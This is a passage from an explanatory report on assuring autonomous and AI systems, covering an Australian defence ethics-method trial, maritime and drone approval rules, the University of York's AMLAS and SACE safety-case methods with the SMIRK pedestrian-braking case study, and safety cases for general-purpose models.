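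In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to a command system that had not been built. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, did the work in about eight weeks between November 2020 and February 2021. The 3A Institute at the Australian National University was a partner in the study.

The study started from Allied IMPACT, a research prototype from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator had used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. The study examined a hypothetical successor, fit for real operations, that would monitor the operator's voice and eye movements. When the operator was under strain, the system would withhold information or take over more tasks.

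Gaetjens used only a modified checklist, without the matrix or the programme plan. She read documents, attended briefings and watched a demonstration of the prototype. She then went through the 20 topics and wrote a fictional scenario wherever the risk looked serious. The seven scenarios covered subjects such as conflicting information, flawed data sets and the transfer of control between operators. They were not tested, because testing was outside the scope of the study.

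The findings are more specific than those on Athena AI. Designers might reasonably hide some information from an overloaded operator, but if that information turns out to matter, it is unclear whether it would be fair to blame the operator. Operators of the prototype also give orders by choosing a "play", a ready-made plan such as "inspect a point". If the list is short, an operator may know of a better plan and have no way to choose it. In both cases the software's design limits what operators can do, but they remain answerable for the result.

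Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence as a whole adopt an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI, improve education for operators, commanders and developers, and set a policy on collecting and using data. They had no time to check existing rules thoroughly, and acknowledged that Defence might already have some that covered these areas.

They thought the method comprehensive and flexible, but they also listed its faults:

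- There were too many topics for a small team, and no way to decide which mattered most. They proposed rating each topic from 1 to 3 for the system in question.
- The method did not define "ethical AI" or "ethical risk", and it used some familiar words unusually. "Accountability", for instance, meant mainly keeping records, rather than who should answer for an outcome.
- Nothing formally connected the facets to the three tools, and the tools needed a guidebook with worked examples.
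- The law facet was too narrow, and data, which affects nearly every other topic, had no place of its own.

This is the better of the two trials, because someone from outside Defence did most of the work and the report openly criticises the method. It wasn't fully independent, because Devitt was again a co-author, and the six experts Gaetjens interviewed included both Devitt and another co-author, Christopher Shanahan. The study shows that the method helps a careful person find good questions quickly. It cannot show that asking them makes a system safer or more lawful, because there was no system to observe and nobody checked what the engineers would have found without the method.

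### What a completed form shows

If every row in the boat's matrix reads "complete", a reader learns that the team considered certain risks and did what it planned. The boat's safety case gives a critic a claim and its evidence to attack, but the matrix has no column for evidence that an action worked or for the remaining risk. A team could add both, and the LEAPP does call for test objectives and methods, but the Australian method sets no level that a system must reach. A completed matrix is therefore evidence of diligence, but only weak evidence that the system is ethical.

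Blanchard and colleagues make the related criticism that Devitt and colleagues don't show how to get from a facet to a specific requirement. Two teams following the method could ask "How can AI be used lawfully?" about the same classifier, and one might require it to recognise 99 per cent of red crosses while the other accepted 90. Blanchard and colleagues also say that the method lacks the wider governance needed to make it repeatable and protect its integrity.

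Blanchard and colleagues think numerical targets alone are not enough, because people tend to aim at the measure and lose sight of the harm it is meant to track. They want auditors to examine institutions and incentives as well as software, and they want some of those auditors to be outsiders. They quote the political scientist Charles Raab, who wrote that an organisation which "simply marks its own homework" cannot validly claim to be trustworthy. Both Australian trials are open to that objection. But Blanchard and colleagues recognise that internal auditors usually have better access to information, and that secrecy makes outside audits harder in defence.

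The Australian tools also give nobody the power to stop a project. The person named in the matrix is responsible for an action, and may well be a junior engineer whose manager wants to meet a deadline. A weapons review could stop a weapon, but the reviewers decide only whether its use would be unlawful, and a lawful system may still be a bad idea. Blanchard and colleagues mention proposals for ethics panels that could veto projects, and distinguish between making people comply with a standard, recording what they did, examining it and imposing consequences. The matrix is good for recording, but to impose consequences Defence would need a contract, a commander or an official with the authority to refuse.

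The method also does not say which facet should take priority when two conflict. A conflict like this is central to the imagined command system. Designers should protect the operator from too much information under human factors, but give the operator enough to be fairly accountable under responsibility, and both demands are reasonable. Blanchard and colleagues compare ethics principles to constitutional principles, which also conflict in particular cases and do not contain a rule for resolving the conflict. They want guidance to say how people should set priorities in a concrete case.

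Defenders of the method can answer some of these criticisms well. Participants at the Canberra workshop had complained that existing principles contradict one another, so Devitt and colleagues offered questions instead of principles. A single ranking fixed in advance would suit neither a weapon nor a supply system well. Gaetjens and colleagues, who had used the method, regarded its flexibility as a strength. Roberson and colleagues say that "perfectionism is the enemy of progress". They also argue that weapons reviews usually come late in a purchase, when changes are difficult, whereas the method brings lawyers and engineers together at the start.

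Blanchard and colleagues do not settle the conflicts either, but leave the choices to each organisation and refer readers to a separate methodology by Taddeo and others. Britain's defence ministry, which has its own AI principles, funded their research through Dstl, but the article does not represent the ministry's views.

The reply succeeds if the method is a way to start a discussion, and a small firm with no ethicist on staff would probably benefit from using it. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the word "assurance" in the programme plan's title. Justified confidence requires a stated claim, evidence for it and someone able to reject it, and the published method leaves its users to supply all three.

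### Defence policy since 2021

In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published its own AI policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported the release on 19 March. The policy covers every stage of a technology's life. The department's web summary, *Artificial intelligence*, calls its commitments "obligations", which include obeying domestic and international law, keeping individuals accountable for decisions made with AI, and taking a risk-based approach.

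It is uncertain how far this binds anyone in practice. In *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, Zena Assaad and Netta Goussac (2026) write that the policy "reads more like a statement of intent" and draws on the policies of Australia's closest allies. Assaad is an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, and Goussac researches AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

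The policy's commitments on law and individual accountability resemble two of the five facets, but most military AI policies contain something similar, so the resemblance doesn't show that the 2019 workshop influenced the text. It is unclear whether the policy requires any project to complete the checklist, the matrix or a LEAPP. The centre's later toolkit for responsible military AI is more likely to include them, because the centre's staff helped write all three. It is also unclear whether Defence requires contractors to use the toolkit.

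In January, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a stronger AI policy for the federal government that again makes exceptions for the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. Defence therefore has to set and enforce its own standards.

Defence is also adopting AI faster, with an "absolute acceleration" over three months, its chief information officer and now also chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told a parliamentary committee, as reported in iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*. He said Defence gets access to the most advanced commercial models through the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The 2021 tools suit a company like the maker of Athena AI, which knows its own training data and can change its design. A team using someone else's general-purpose model could still describe the context and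 name an owner for each risk, but it would struggle to trace a failure back to the training data.

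## Approving autonomous vessels and aircraft in Australia

Teams using the Australian ethics method decided for themselves whether their answers were good enough. Anyone who wants to operate an uncrewed boat or aircraft also needs permission from a regulator, who can refuse it or attach conditions. This is difficult for regulators because their laws assume a master aboard the ship and a pilot in the cockpit.

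### Rules that assume someone is aboard

The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) regulates civil vessels. Under the National Law, a 2012 act covering commercial vessels in Australian waters, an owner normally needs two certificates. A certificate of survey confirms that the vessel meets construction and equipment standards. A certificate of operation sets the conditions for using the vessel, including how and where it may operate (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The master and crew need certificates of competency.

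*Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* (Horne, 2022), written on behalf of the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, explains why an uncrewed boat cannot meet these requirements. The law defines crew as people working "on board", so a qualified person who watches the boat from shore doesn't count as crew. Its definition of a master doesn't mention being on board. Even so, AMSA had not accepted a remote supervisor as the one person required on a boat under 12 metres. The competency certificates did not allow their holders to do their duties from shore, and no rule set out what a remote operator should know.

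The law also covers things that few people would call vessels. Horne's example is a one-metre research submersible, which AMSA had to exempt at some expense to itself and the owner. In *Autonomous vessels in Australia*, AMSA takes the view that the legal definitions of "vessel" are very broad, so uncrewed craft fall under the same rules as any other. The maritime lawyers' association MLAANZ, however, finds a strong argument that a remotely operated craft is a vessel, but considers the law much less clear for one that operates without human supervision.

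When a rule doesn't suit a vessel, its owner can propose an equivalent or seek an exemption. An equivalent, such as a different material or piece of equipment, must be at least as effective as the standard one. AMSA does not accept equivalents for crewing, so a boat with nobody aboard needs an exemption. The owner must show extraordinary reasons for not complying, and the arrangement must not jeopardise safety. Horne reported that every owner of an autonomous vessel had to seek an exemption, and called this route "inefficient, opaque, and uncertain".

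### Which regulator covers which craft

| Craft | Regulator | Usual permission |
|---|---|---|
| Civil vessel in Australian waters | AMSA, under the National Law | Certificates of survey and operation, or exemptions |
| Civil vessel on overseas voyages | AMSA, under the Navigation Act 2012 | Certificates based on international conventions |
| Military vessel | Defence Seaworthiness Regulator | A seaworthiness case |
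| Civil aircraft | Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) | An operator's certificate, plus approval for flight beyond the pilot's sight |
| Military aircraft | Defence Aviation Safety Authority | Authorisation under Defence's own aviation rules |

A vessel counts as a "defence vessel" outside the National Law if it serves a military purpose, is under the command of a member of the armed forces, carries external marks of nationality and is "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". A government vessel used only as a naval auxiliary also qualifies. A prototype that a company builds and tests with its own civilian staff usually meets neither definition, even if the navy is paying for it, so it needs AMSA's permission. Horne wanted the law to exclude vessels built for Defence or operated on its instructions.

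No court has yet decided whether a boat with no seafarers could qualify as a warship, and only a court could settle the question. In *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, Horne, Grimley and colleagues (2024) think the legal literature suggests that it could. They quote Rain Liivoja and other lawyers, who argue that command does not require a person to oversee every decision, as long as the system carries out the commander's intent. When they wrote, no autonomous vessel on Defence's register flew the national flag or the naval ensign. Flying either would generally mean that Defence accepted the vessel as a warship or naval auxiliary.

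Defence's own system starts from the vessel's task, whereas AMSA starts from fixed requirements and grants exceptions. A senior officer called the Capability Manager proposes which standards the vessel will meet. The officer must then justify them in a seaworthiness case, arguing that the vessel is likely to achieve its task and that its hazards have been eliminated or minimised "so far as is reasonably practicable". For an autonomous vessel, the case should also cover risks such as false GPS signals or a lost boat remaining in the ocean as debris.

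The Australian Department of Defence's *Division 5 Section 0 Chapter 01 General Requirements Part 1* (2024) adds more detailed engineering rules and sorts remote and autonomous vessels into classes. Uncrewed surface vessels of 24 metres or more have their own class, and the naval classification authority must agree the arrangements for any unconventional design. Horne and colleagues conclude that the seaworthiness system can cope with autonomous vessels if Defence supplies good guidance. They all worked for the office that runs the system, and Rachel Horne, the lead author, had moved there from the Australian centre.

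### One small boat, step by step

The centre's main contribution to vessel approvals is a national code of practice for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, which it published in April 2022. The code covers the design, construction, survey and operation of a vessel. According to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles*, the team began by reviewing similar codes, including a British one. The code is voluntary. Builders who follow it still need AMSA's permission, and AMSA can also give permission to builders who don't follow it.

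In *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) Australian Code of Practice*, Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024) describe how their company, the ship designer Gibbs & Cox Australia, used the code for EMAPS, a prototype boat that draws its power from the environment. The boat is 5.85 metres long, weighs 1,200 kilograms fully loaded, normally travels at 6 knots and can reach 17.

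The first step was to work out what kind of vessel EMAPS was. It was a domestic commercial vessel, but it fitted none of AMSA's categories for those vessels. It also wasn't "novel", because AMSA's *Novel Vessels Policy Statement* (2022) applies that label only to autonomous vessels that are longer than 12 metres or intended to carry people, and to certain other technologies such as large batteries.

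The next question was whether the boat needed a survey certificate. Both AMSA's guidance and the code allow exemptions for boats under 12 metres that operate at no more than 10 knots. EMAPS was short enough but could go faster, so on a literal reading it needed the certificate. After discussion, AMSA's staff concluded that an exemption fit the intent of the guidance.

The code also limits the kinetic energy of boats without a survey certificate, because a heavier or faster boat does more damage in a collision. Stotz and colleagues calculated that EMAPS would exceed the limit at 17 knots and meet it at 10, but their figures are unreliable because they used knots in a formula that requires metres per second. With the speeds converted, the boat's kinetic energy is about 46 kilojoules at 17 knots and 16 at 10.

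The code then sets out the documents to prepare. The team described how the boat would be used, assessed the risks in its design, wrote a safety management system, worked out what crew it needed and checked it against the international collision regulations. The centre's worked examples for two similar boats were the most useful because they showed the team what an acceptable answer looked like. Stotz and colleagues found that writing operating and emergency procedures revealed more hazards than the formal failure analysis, which they call a "somewhat arbitrary procedural necessity".

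AMSA-accredited surveyors, one for the platform and one for the electrical systems, checked the plans, then the construction and finally the finished boat. The company planned to apply for permissions in this order:

1. A sea-trials exemption of up to 14 days, for which an accredited surveyor has to sign that the boat can operate safely.
2. A temporary exemption of 90 days for further trials. The owner can apply again, but AMSA does not guarantee another.
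3. A specific exemption from the survey certificate, supported by results from the trials.
4. A certificate of operation, with an exemption from having crew on board.

A vessel exempt from carrying crew still needs a qualified operator. The company sent one person to an uncrewed-vessel course at the Australian Maritime College. The software would steer the boat and run its systems, while the operator watched from a shore control station and could take over at any moment.

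AMSA usually confines exempt boats to coastal and sheltered waters, bars them from towing and from carrying people or dangerous goods, and expects a rescue vessel to be able to reach them within six hours. The boats must stay afloat if their largest compartment floods, and AMSA may also require an inspection every five years.

Stotz and colleagues had drafted the exemption applications but not submitted them, so their account does not include a decision from AMSA. AMSA had approved an earlier boat, the 5.5-metre C-Worker 5, which was the subject of its first enquiry about an uncrewed survey vessel in late 2016. According to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia, AMSA inspected the boat in detail, considered the risks of its operation, and issued an exemption and a certificate of operation with conditions. The boat later surveyed fish habitat on Perth's Swan River.

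### An aircraft beyond its pilot's sight

Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, which is a problem for aircraft with no pilot on board. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) normally requires the person flying a drone to keep it in sight and below 120 metres. An operator who wants to fly further away needs separate approval, and can support the application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). This method, developed by an international group of aviation regulators called JARUS, requires more evidence for flights that could do more harm.

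Suppose an operator wants to inspect a pipeline across cattle country near Cloncurry, in north-west Queensland, with a 15-kilogram drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and flies at 25 metres a second. Under SORA version 2.0, published in 2019, the assessment has three main steps.

The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and energy and on who is underneath. This drone carries about 4.7 kilojoules, well inside the 34-kilojoule limit for aircraft up to three metres across. Flying one of these out of sight over a sparsely populated area gives class 4. A good parachute could lower the class, and a poor emergency plan would raise it by one. With an adequate plan and no parachute, the class stays at 4.

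The air risk class comes next and ranges from "a", where the drone is very unlikely to meet another aircraft, to "d", which includes busy airspace around airports. A low flight in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside is class "b", and the operator still needs some way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

Finally, the operator looks up the two classes in a grid, which gives a required level of assurance from I to VI. Ground class 4 and air class "b" give level III. The level determines how rigorously the operator has to meet 24 safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and aircraft design. The operator's own declaration is enough for an objective with a low requirement. The operator needs supporting evidence for a medium requirement and a check by a competent third party for a high one.

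The same drone could end up at very different levels:

| Flight (same drone, adequate emergency plan) | Ground risk | Air risk | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed range with nobody below, reserved airspace | 2 | a | I |
| Cattle country, low, uncontrolled airspace | 4 | b | III |
| Over a suburb, low, uncontrolled airspace | 6 | c | V |

The drone is the same in every row, so an operator can reduce the evidence needed by choosing an emptier place, without improving the software. This is sensible for safety, since a crash in an empty paddock hurts nobody, but it means that approved flights alone do not show that the software is good. SORA version 2.5, published in 2024, uses population density in place of these broad descriptions, so it may put some flights in a different class.

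### Test ranges and temporary permits

Developers need a way to collect evidence before they qualify for full approval. AMSA's 14-day and 90-day exemptions work as a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time and under supervision. Test ranges serve a similar purpose by limiting risk through their location. One of the aims of the centre's common-good work was to support Queensland's air, land and marine ranges. The state's flight test range at Cloncurry is in open country with few people on the ground, which counts in an applicant's favour at the second step down in the table above.

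ReefWorks, near Townsville, is the marine range of the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS). In September 2022 the centre held a showcase there. BTB Marine, James Cook University, Unique Group and AIMS took part, and three other firms had static displays. AIMS reported that both AMSA and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority had to approve the event. Horne and colleagues say that such events test the limits of the rules and that "learning by doing" is among the best ways to find the gaps. AIMS's account covers who took part but includes no results on how well any boat navigated.

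There appear to be no public figures on how many approvals followed from the ranges or how long AMSA takes. Stotz and colleagues say only that processing a temporary exemption can be "lengthy", although they praise AMSA's staff as responsive. Delay matters more for these vessels than for ordinary ships. Horne notes that a new version may replace a prototype after only six months, so two 90-day permits could cover its whole life.

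### The software inside an approved boat

AMSA's conditions greatly limit the harm a boat can cause. If a 1,200-kilogram boat travels at 6 knots near the coast, with an operator watching, a mistake by its software will probably do little harm. This is a good reason to let such boats operate, but a weak basis for trusting the same software in a larger boat or in one that has lost contact with the shore.

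AMSA asks for a failure mode and effects analysis of any system affected by automation. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. The method suits a pump or a radio link, which usually either works or doesn't. A learned model can run without a fault and still produce a confident wrong answer, as the mine classifier did in the estuary. An engineer could list "wrong label" as a failure, but the analysis would not show how often it happens in silt.

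Horne points out that marine surveyors generally lack the training to check software or how algorithms perform, and that code that keeps learning may become entirely different from the version AMSA approved. An inspection normally includes testing, but AMSA lets the inspector rely on third-party documents where appropriate. Its examples include expert reports from "automation system designers and manufacturers", so the company that made the software could also be vouching for it.

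After working through the process, Stotz and colleagues asked for standards for autonomy software and its security, a way to certify both the software and the shore control station, and rules on what a boat must do when it loses communications. Horne and colleagues found that Defence also had no tailored technical standard apart from the voluntary code. A seaworthiness case can include evidence about a learned model, and the University of York's method for safety cases could supply some of the structure, but a Capability Manager has to decide to ask for that evidence.

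Even strong evidence about the estuary boat's navigation would not cover its mine classifier, because AMSA is concerned with people, other vessels and the environment around the boat. The boat could meet every condition on its certificate and keep clear of all other traffic, yet still report a mine as a rock.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of AMSA's recent changes have improved the existing system. Its update to the temporary exemption that developers use for trials took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Boating Industry Association. A new version of the rules on certificates of operation followed on 1 June 2025. AMSA's *Annual Regulatory Program 2025-26* describes the purpose of the new rules as making safety management systems clearer and more practical.

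AMSA's *Consultation* (2026), which ran from February to April, proposed that recognised organisations, the outside bodies the regulator authorises to survey ships, should write technical specifications for novel vessels and then survey the vessels against them. The proposed start date is 1 February 2027. The consultation's examples are electric boats and new fuels, and it doesn't mention autonomous craft. But AMSA's 2022 policy counts autonomous vessels over 12 metres as novel, so the change may well apply to them.

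One of AMSA's examples suggests how it could deal with software. The example is an 11.8-metre electric boat that rises out of the water on foils, and no existing standard fully covers the foils' control system. Under the proposal, the boat would have to demonstrate stable travel on its foils, safe transitions and a controlled fallback if the control system fails. A recognised organisation could set similar tests for navigation software, such as whether a boat stops safely when its sensors disagree, although AMSA has not proposed this.

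AMSA promised a new and sustainable approach to autonomous vessels on its website, last updated in August 2022, but its 2026-27 program contains no project dedicated to them. AMSA does plan to redesign marine surveyor accreditation over several years, which could help if the new scheme admits people who understand software.

*Australia approves SEASAT Lightfish for naval operations* (Naval Today, 30 October 2026) reported that Defence's seaworthiness program had issued its first Naval Permit to Operate, to the Lightfish autonomous surface vessel.

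International rules are also changing slowly. The International Maritime Organization adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*. Under the code, a human master must remain responsible for the ship at all times and be able to intervene when necessary, but need not be on board. Adopting the same principle for small boats would remove one of the obstacles in Australian law. The organisation aims to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

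## The University of York's safety cases for machine learning

Australia's regulators had no tailored standard for the software in autonomous boats, so builders using machine learning needed another way to organise their safety evidence. The University of York publishes a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). A team that follows it builds its safety case document by document while training the model.

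York's research on safety cases for machine learning is civil. It came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million effort that ran from 2018 to 2023, funded by the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds work on engineering safety. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world and trained more than 1,000 people. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in spring 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the centre as a £10 million partnership.

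The method's main text is Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Two defence scientists from Dstl, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, reviewed a draft. AMLAS took its four tests of good training data from an earlier paper that Ashmore wrote with two York academics. Dstl later used York's work in its own assurance guidance.

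### An argument with blanks in it

The method centres on argument patterns, which are safety arguments with blanks that a team fills in with its own component, requirements and results. York draws the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format common in safety engineering. Each diagram has a claim at the top, such as "the model satisfies its safety requirements". Lines lead down from it to smaller claims, and from those to evidence. Side boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the reasons for arguing this way, so a critic can see what the argument depends on.

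Each of the six stages of AMLAS ends with a completed pattern, and together these patterns make up the safety case for the machine-learned component.

| Stage | Main inputs | Top claim of the pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The component meets the safety requirements given to it, in the defined environment | Record of which requirements the component carries; the later stages supply the rest |
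| Safety requirements | The component's requirements in plain words | The model satisfies them | Results of expert review or simulation |
| Data | Measurable requirements for the model | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Justification of the data requirements; log of how the team made the data; validation results |
| Learning | Model requirements, development data, internal test data | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results |
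| Verification | Model requirements, the model, unseen verification data | The model meets each requirement | Test results or proofs; log showing independence from the developers |
| Deployment | The model, the system requirements, realistic scenarios | The requirements still hold once the component is in the system | Integration tests; log of expected errors |

A team can go back to an earlier stage at any point, and usually has to. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, including most image classifiers.

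### A pedestrian detector from start to finish

The example that Hawkins and colleagues return to most often is a self-driving car that has to notice people at a crossing.

In scoping, safety engineers first work out how the car could hurt someone and how a mistake by the camera system could contribute. They then state the detector's task in plain words: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. If a radar can also find the person, or a driver can take over, the detector may not need to be as good. But drivers can come to rely too heavily on automation, and the engineers should allow for that. AMLAS does not check whether they chose the right task. The pattern lists the task's correctness as an assumption, which the safety case for the whole car has to justify.

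In the second stage, the team turns "identify" into measurable requirements. One performance requirement is that the detector must register any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, a figure given only as an illustration. One robustness requirement is that it must do so whatever the person's pose relative to the camera. A team can test its own figure by simulating a car whose detector exactly meets the requirements. If the simulated car still hits people, the requirement is wrong, and even a better-trained model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

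The pose requirement affects the data, because a model trained only on pictures of people standing upright may miss someone bending to tie a shoelace. Hawkins and colleagues want the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the detector, relevant pictures come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be, and complete data cover each pose in each kind of light. Accurate data have consistent labels, including for people half hidden behind a parked van. In balanced data, no group dominates. As a warning, the guidance cites a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, because 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. Some pictures are too dangerous to collect, such as a child running out in front of a fast car. The team may simulate these, but it has to explain why the difference between simulation and reality doesn't matter.

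The team then divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and check it on the second, but never see the third, the verification data. If they knew which pictures would be used to test the model, they could find a version that did well on those pictures without being any better at similar ones.

During learning, the developers choose a type of model, train many versions and log the reasons for their choices. If internal tests show that the detector fails more often in bright sunlight, the developers go back to the data stage and collect more sunny pictures. If they choose a version that misses fewer people but causes more braking for litter bins, the log should show who accepted that trade-off and why.

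Verification should be sufficiently independent of development, which for a critical model can mean using separate engineers or even a separate organisation. The verifiers try to make the detector fail by testing it on realistic but rare combinations, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, which are unlikely to appear in ordinary driving data. They may also use mathematical proof, but proving that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture cannot change its label gives little evidence of how the detector performs in rain.

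The last stage puts the model in the car. The earlier stages assumed daylight, so the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it drops below a set level. The designers also have to plan for the detector's mistakes. A pedestrian cannot vanish from a crossing, so the software can ignore a gap of a few frames. It can also decide by majority over several frames. If a detector found a person in 93 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, a majority vote over five frames would miss that person only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But neighbouring frames show the same clothes in the same light, so the detector tends to fail on several in a row, and the real gain is smaller.

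### A Swedish team tries the method

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public account of outsiders using AMLAS. Over two years, a Swedish research institute and several companies built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues believe their work was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its York developers, who did give them a workshop.

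The team limited the operating context to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour. Even for this narrow context, the safety case included all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The team took its accuracy target of 93 per cent from the illustration in York's guidance and then checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests.

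When people from the partner organisations inspected the requirements, they found gaps and added two more, on pedestrians' size and appearance. During development, the team also found that one of SMIRK's safeguards, described below, was unreliable for objects very close to the car, so they switched it off for any within 10 metres.

Engineers from a company that had not built the model ran the detector's verification test on 208,884 images. On its own, the detector drew 0.21 false boxes per 100 images, above the limit of 0.1, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. SMIRK therefore has a "safety cage", a second model that rejects objects unlike those in the training pictures. The cage cut false detections to 0.015 per 100 images but made SMIRK miss more real people. Within 50 metres, the share of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. SMIRK still passed, because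 the limit was 7 per cent.

The verification set contains only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. According to the published counts, the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. The three figures went through the same scripted scenes, so he probably appears in about a third of the close images. If so, SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of those images, which is above the limit that the three figures met as a group. This is probably because the developers had trained the cage on three adults in ordinary clothes, and he looked different.

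Borg and colleagues looked closely at the results for children, whom they called the "most troublesome" group. They concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, including that the detector identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The road worker's figures make that conclusion doubtful. They also show that a system can correctly flag something as unfamiliar and still respond badly. SMIRK doesn't brake for an object it flags this way, whereas a mine-hunting boat should call its operator.

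### What a clean test record proves

The calculation behind the mine-hunting boat's 150 dummy mines works for any failure rate. If testers see no misses in *n* independent trials, they can rule out a miss rate of *p* or worse, at 95 per cent confidence, once the chance of such a run at that rate falls to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To rule out a miss rate above 0.001, the testers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If they see one miss, they need about 4,700.

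The formula requires independent trials, a condition that is hard to meet. About 203,000 of SMIRK's verification images show a pedestrian. If SMIRK had detected the pedestrian in every one, and each image counted as a trial, the formula would rule out a miss rate above about one in 68,000. But the images are video frames, ten per second, from 1,848 scripted scenes, and if each scene counts as a trial, the bound is only about one in 600. The scenes use just three human figures, so there are only three trials of how SMIRK would treat a new person, and three successes would rule out only a miss rate above 63 per cent.

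The calculation also fails if the trials don't match the operating context. Suppose the car has 3,000 clean encounters in daylight, then goes into service in a town where a tenth of its encounters happen at dusk, and it misses half the people it meets at dusk. Its overall miss rate is then about 5 per cent, fifty times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. The formula doesn't account for light, so its result stays the same. The statistical argument therefore depends on the car's light sensor, which hands over to the driver as it gets dark, so that the system operates only in the conditions in which it was tested.

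Under AMLAS, verifiers are supposed to concentrate on difficult cases, which is a good way to find faults. But a set full of difficult cases isn't a random sample of ordinary use, so its failure rate can't be used as the failure rate on the road. A team that wants both to find faults and to estimate that rate has to collect two sets. It also can't measure a rate for every combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. To rule out a failure rate above 0.001 in each of them, testers would need about 50 million independent pictures.

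### From the model to the whole system

SMIRK's car hit the pedestrian in two of its 25 main test scenarios. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the other started 15 metres away. The detector recognised both at the first possible moment, so a better model would not have prevented either collision. The car might have needed to drive more slowly or look further ahead, and a safety case for the detector alone does not cover those choices.

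York wrote a companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), for the system as a whole. Its funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, calls it the first detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems, in *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*. SACE applies to systems that can take decisions free from direct human control. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), it has eight stages, which engineers repeat as they learn more. They analyse the system in its environment and derive the safety requirements. AMLAS takes such requirements as given, so a team could use SACE to decide what the car must do and AMLAS to show that the detector meets the requirements that fall to it.

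The railway study based its own method on SACE, for trains that are still at the concept stage. It describes SACE's environments as "complex but known". That may be a reasonable description of a town for a car, but in military work an adversary will try to create conditions the designers did not know about. SMIRK's safety case leaves out deliberate attacks because the automotive standard it follows excludes them, and AMLAS mentions hostile inputs only briefly, as one source of error among several. Defence bodies that use York's structure therefore have to account for adversaries themselves.

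### General-purpose models

York's later work extends the approach to ethics and to large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its method for "principles-based ethics assurance", PRAISE, applies the idea of an assurance case to ethical principles.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety argument. The argument builds on PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. Habli and colleagues hold a narrow classifier and a general-purpose model to the same established norms. The argument has to be traceable and sensitive to context, and the effort has to be in proportion to the risk.

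A safety case is harder to make for a general-purpose model than for the pedestrian detector, which has one job, a defined environment and a labelled answer for every picture. A general-purpose model has none of these, since one user may ask it to summarise a report and the next to plan a supply convoy. If context matters as much as Habli and colleagues believe, each use of the model probably needs its own safety case, which is a heavy burden for an organisation that buys a single model for many purposes.

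The companies that build the largest models have also begun to write about safety cases, and York's researchers think they have misunderstood the idea. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed this literature, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They found that most of it focuses on the moment of release. Developers finish a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and argue that it is safe because the tests found none. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are one part of the argument for its safety. They also criticise an example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

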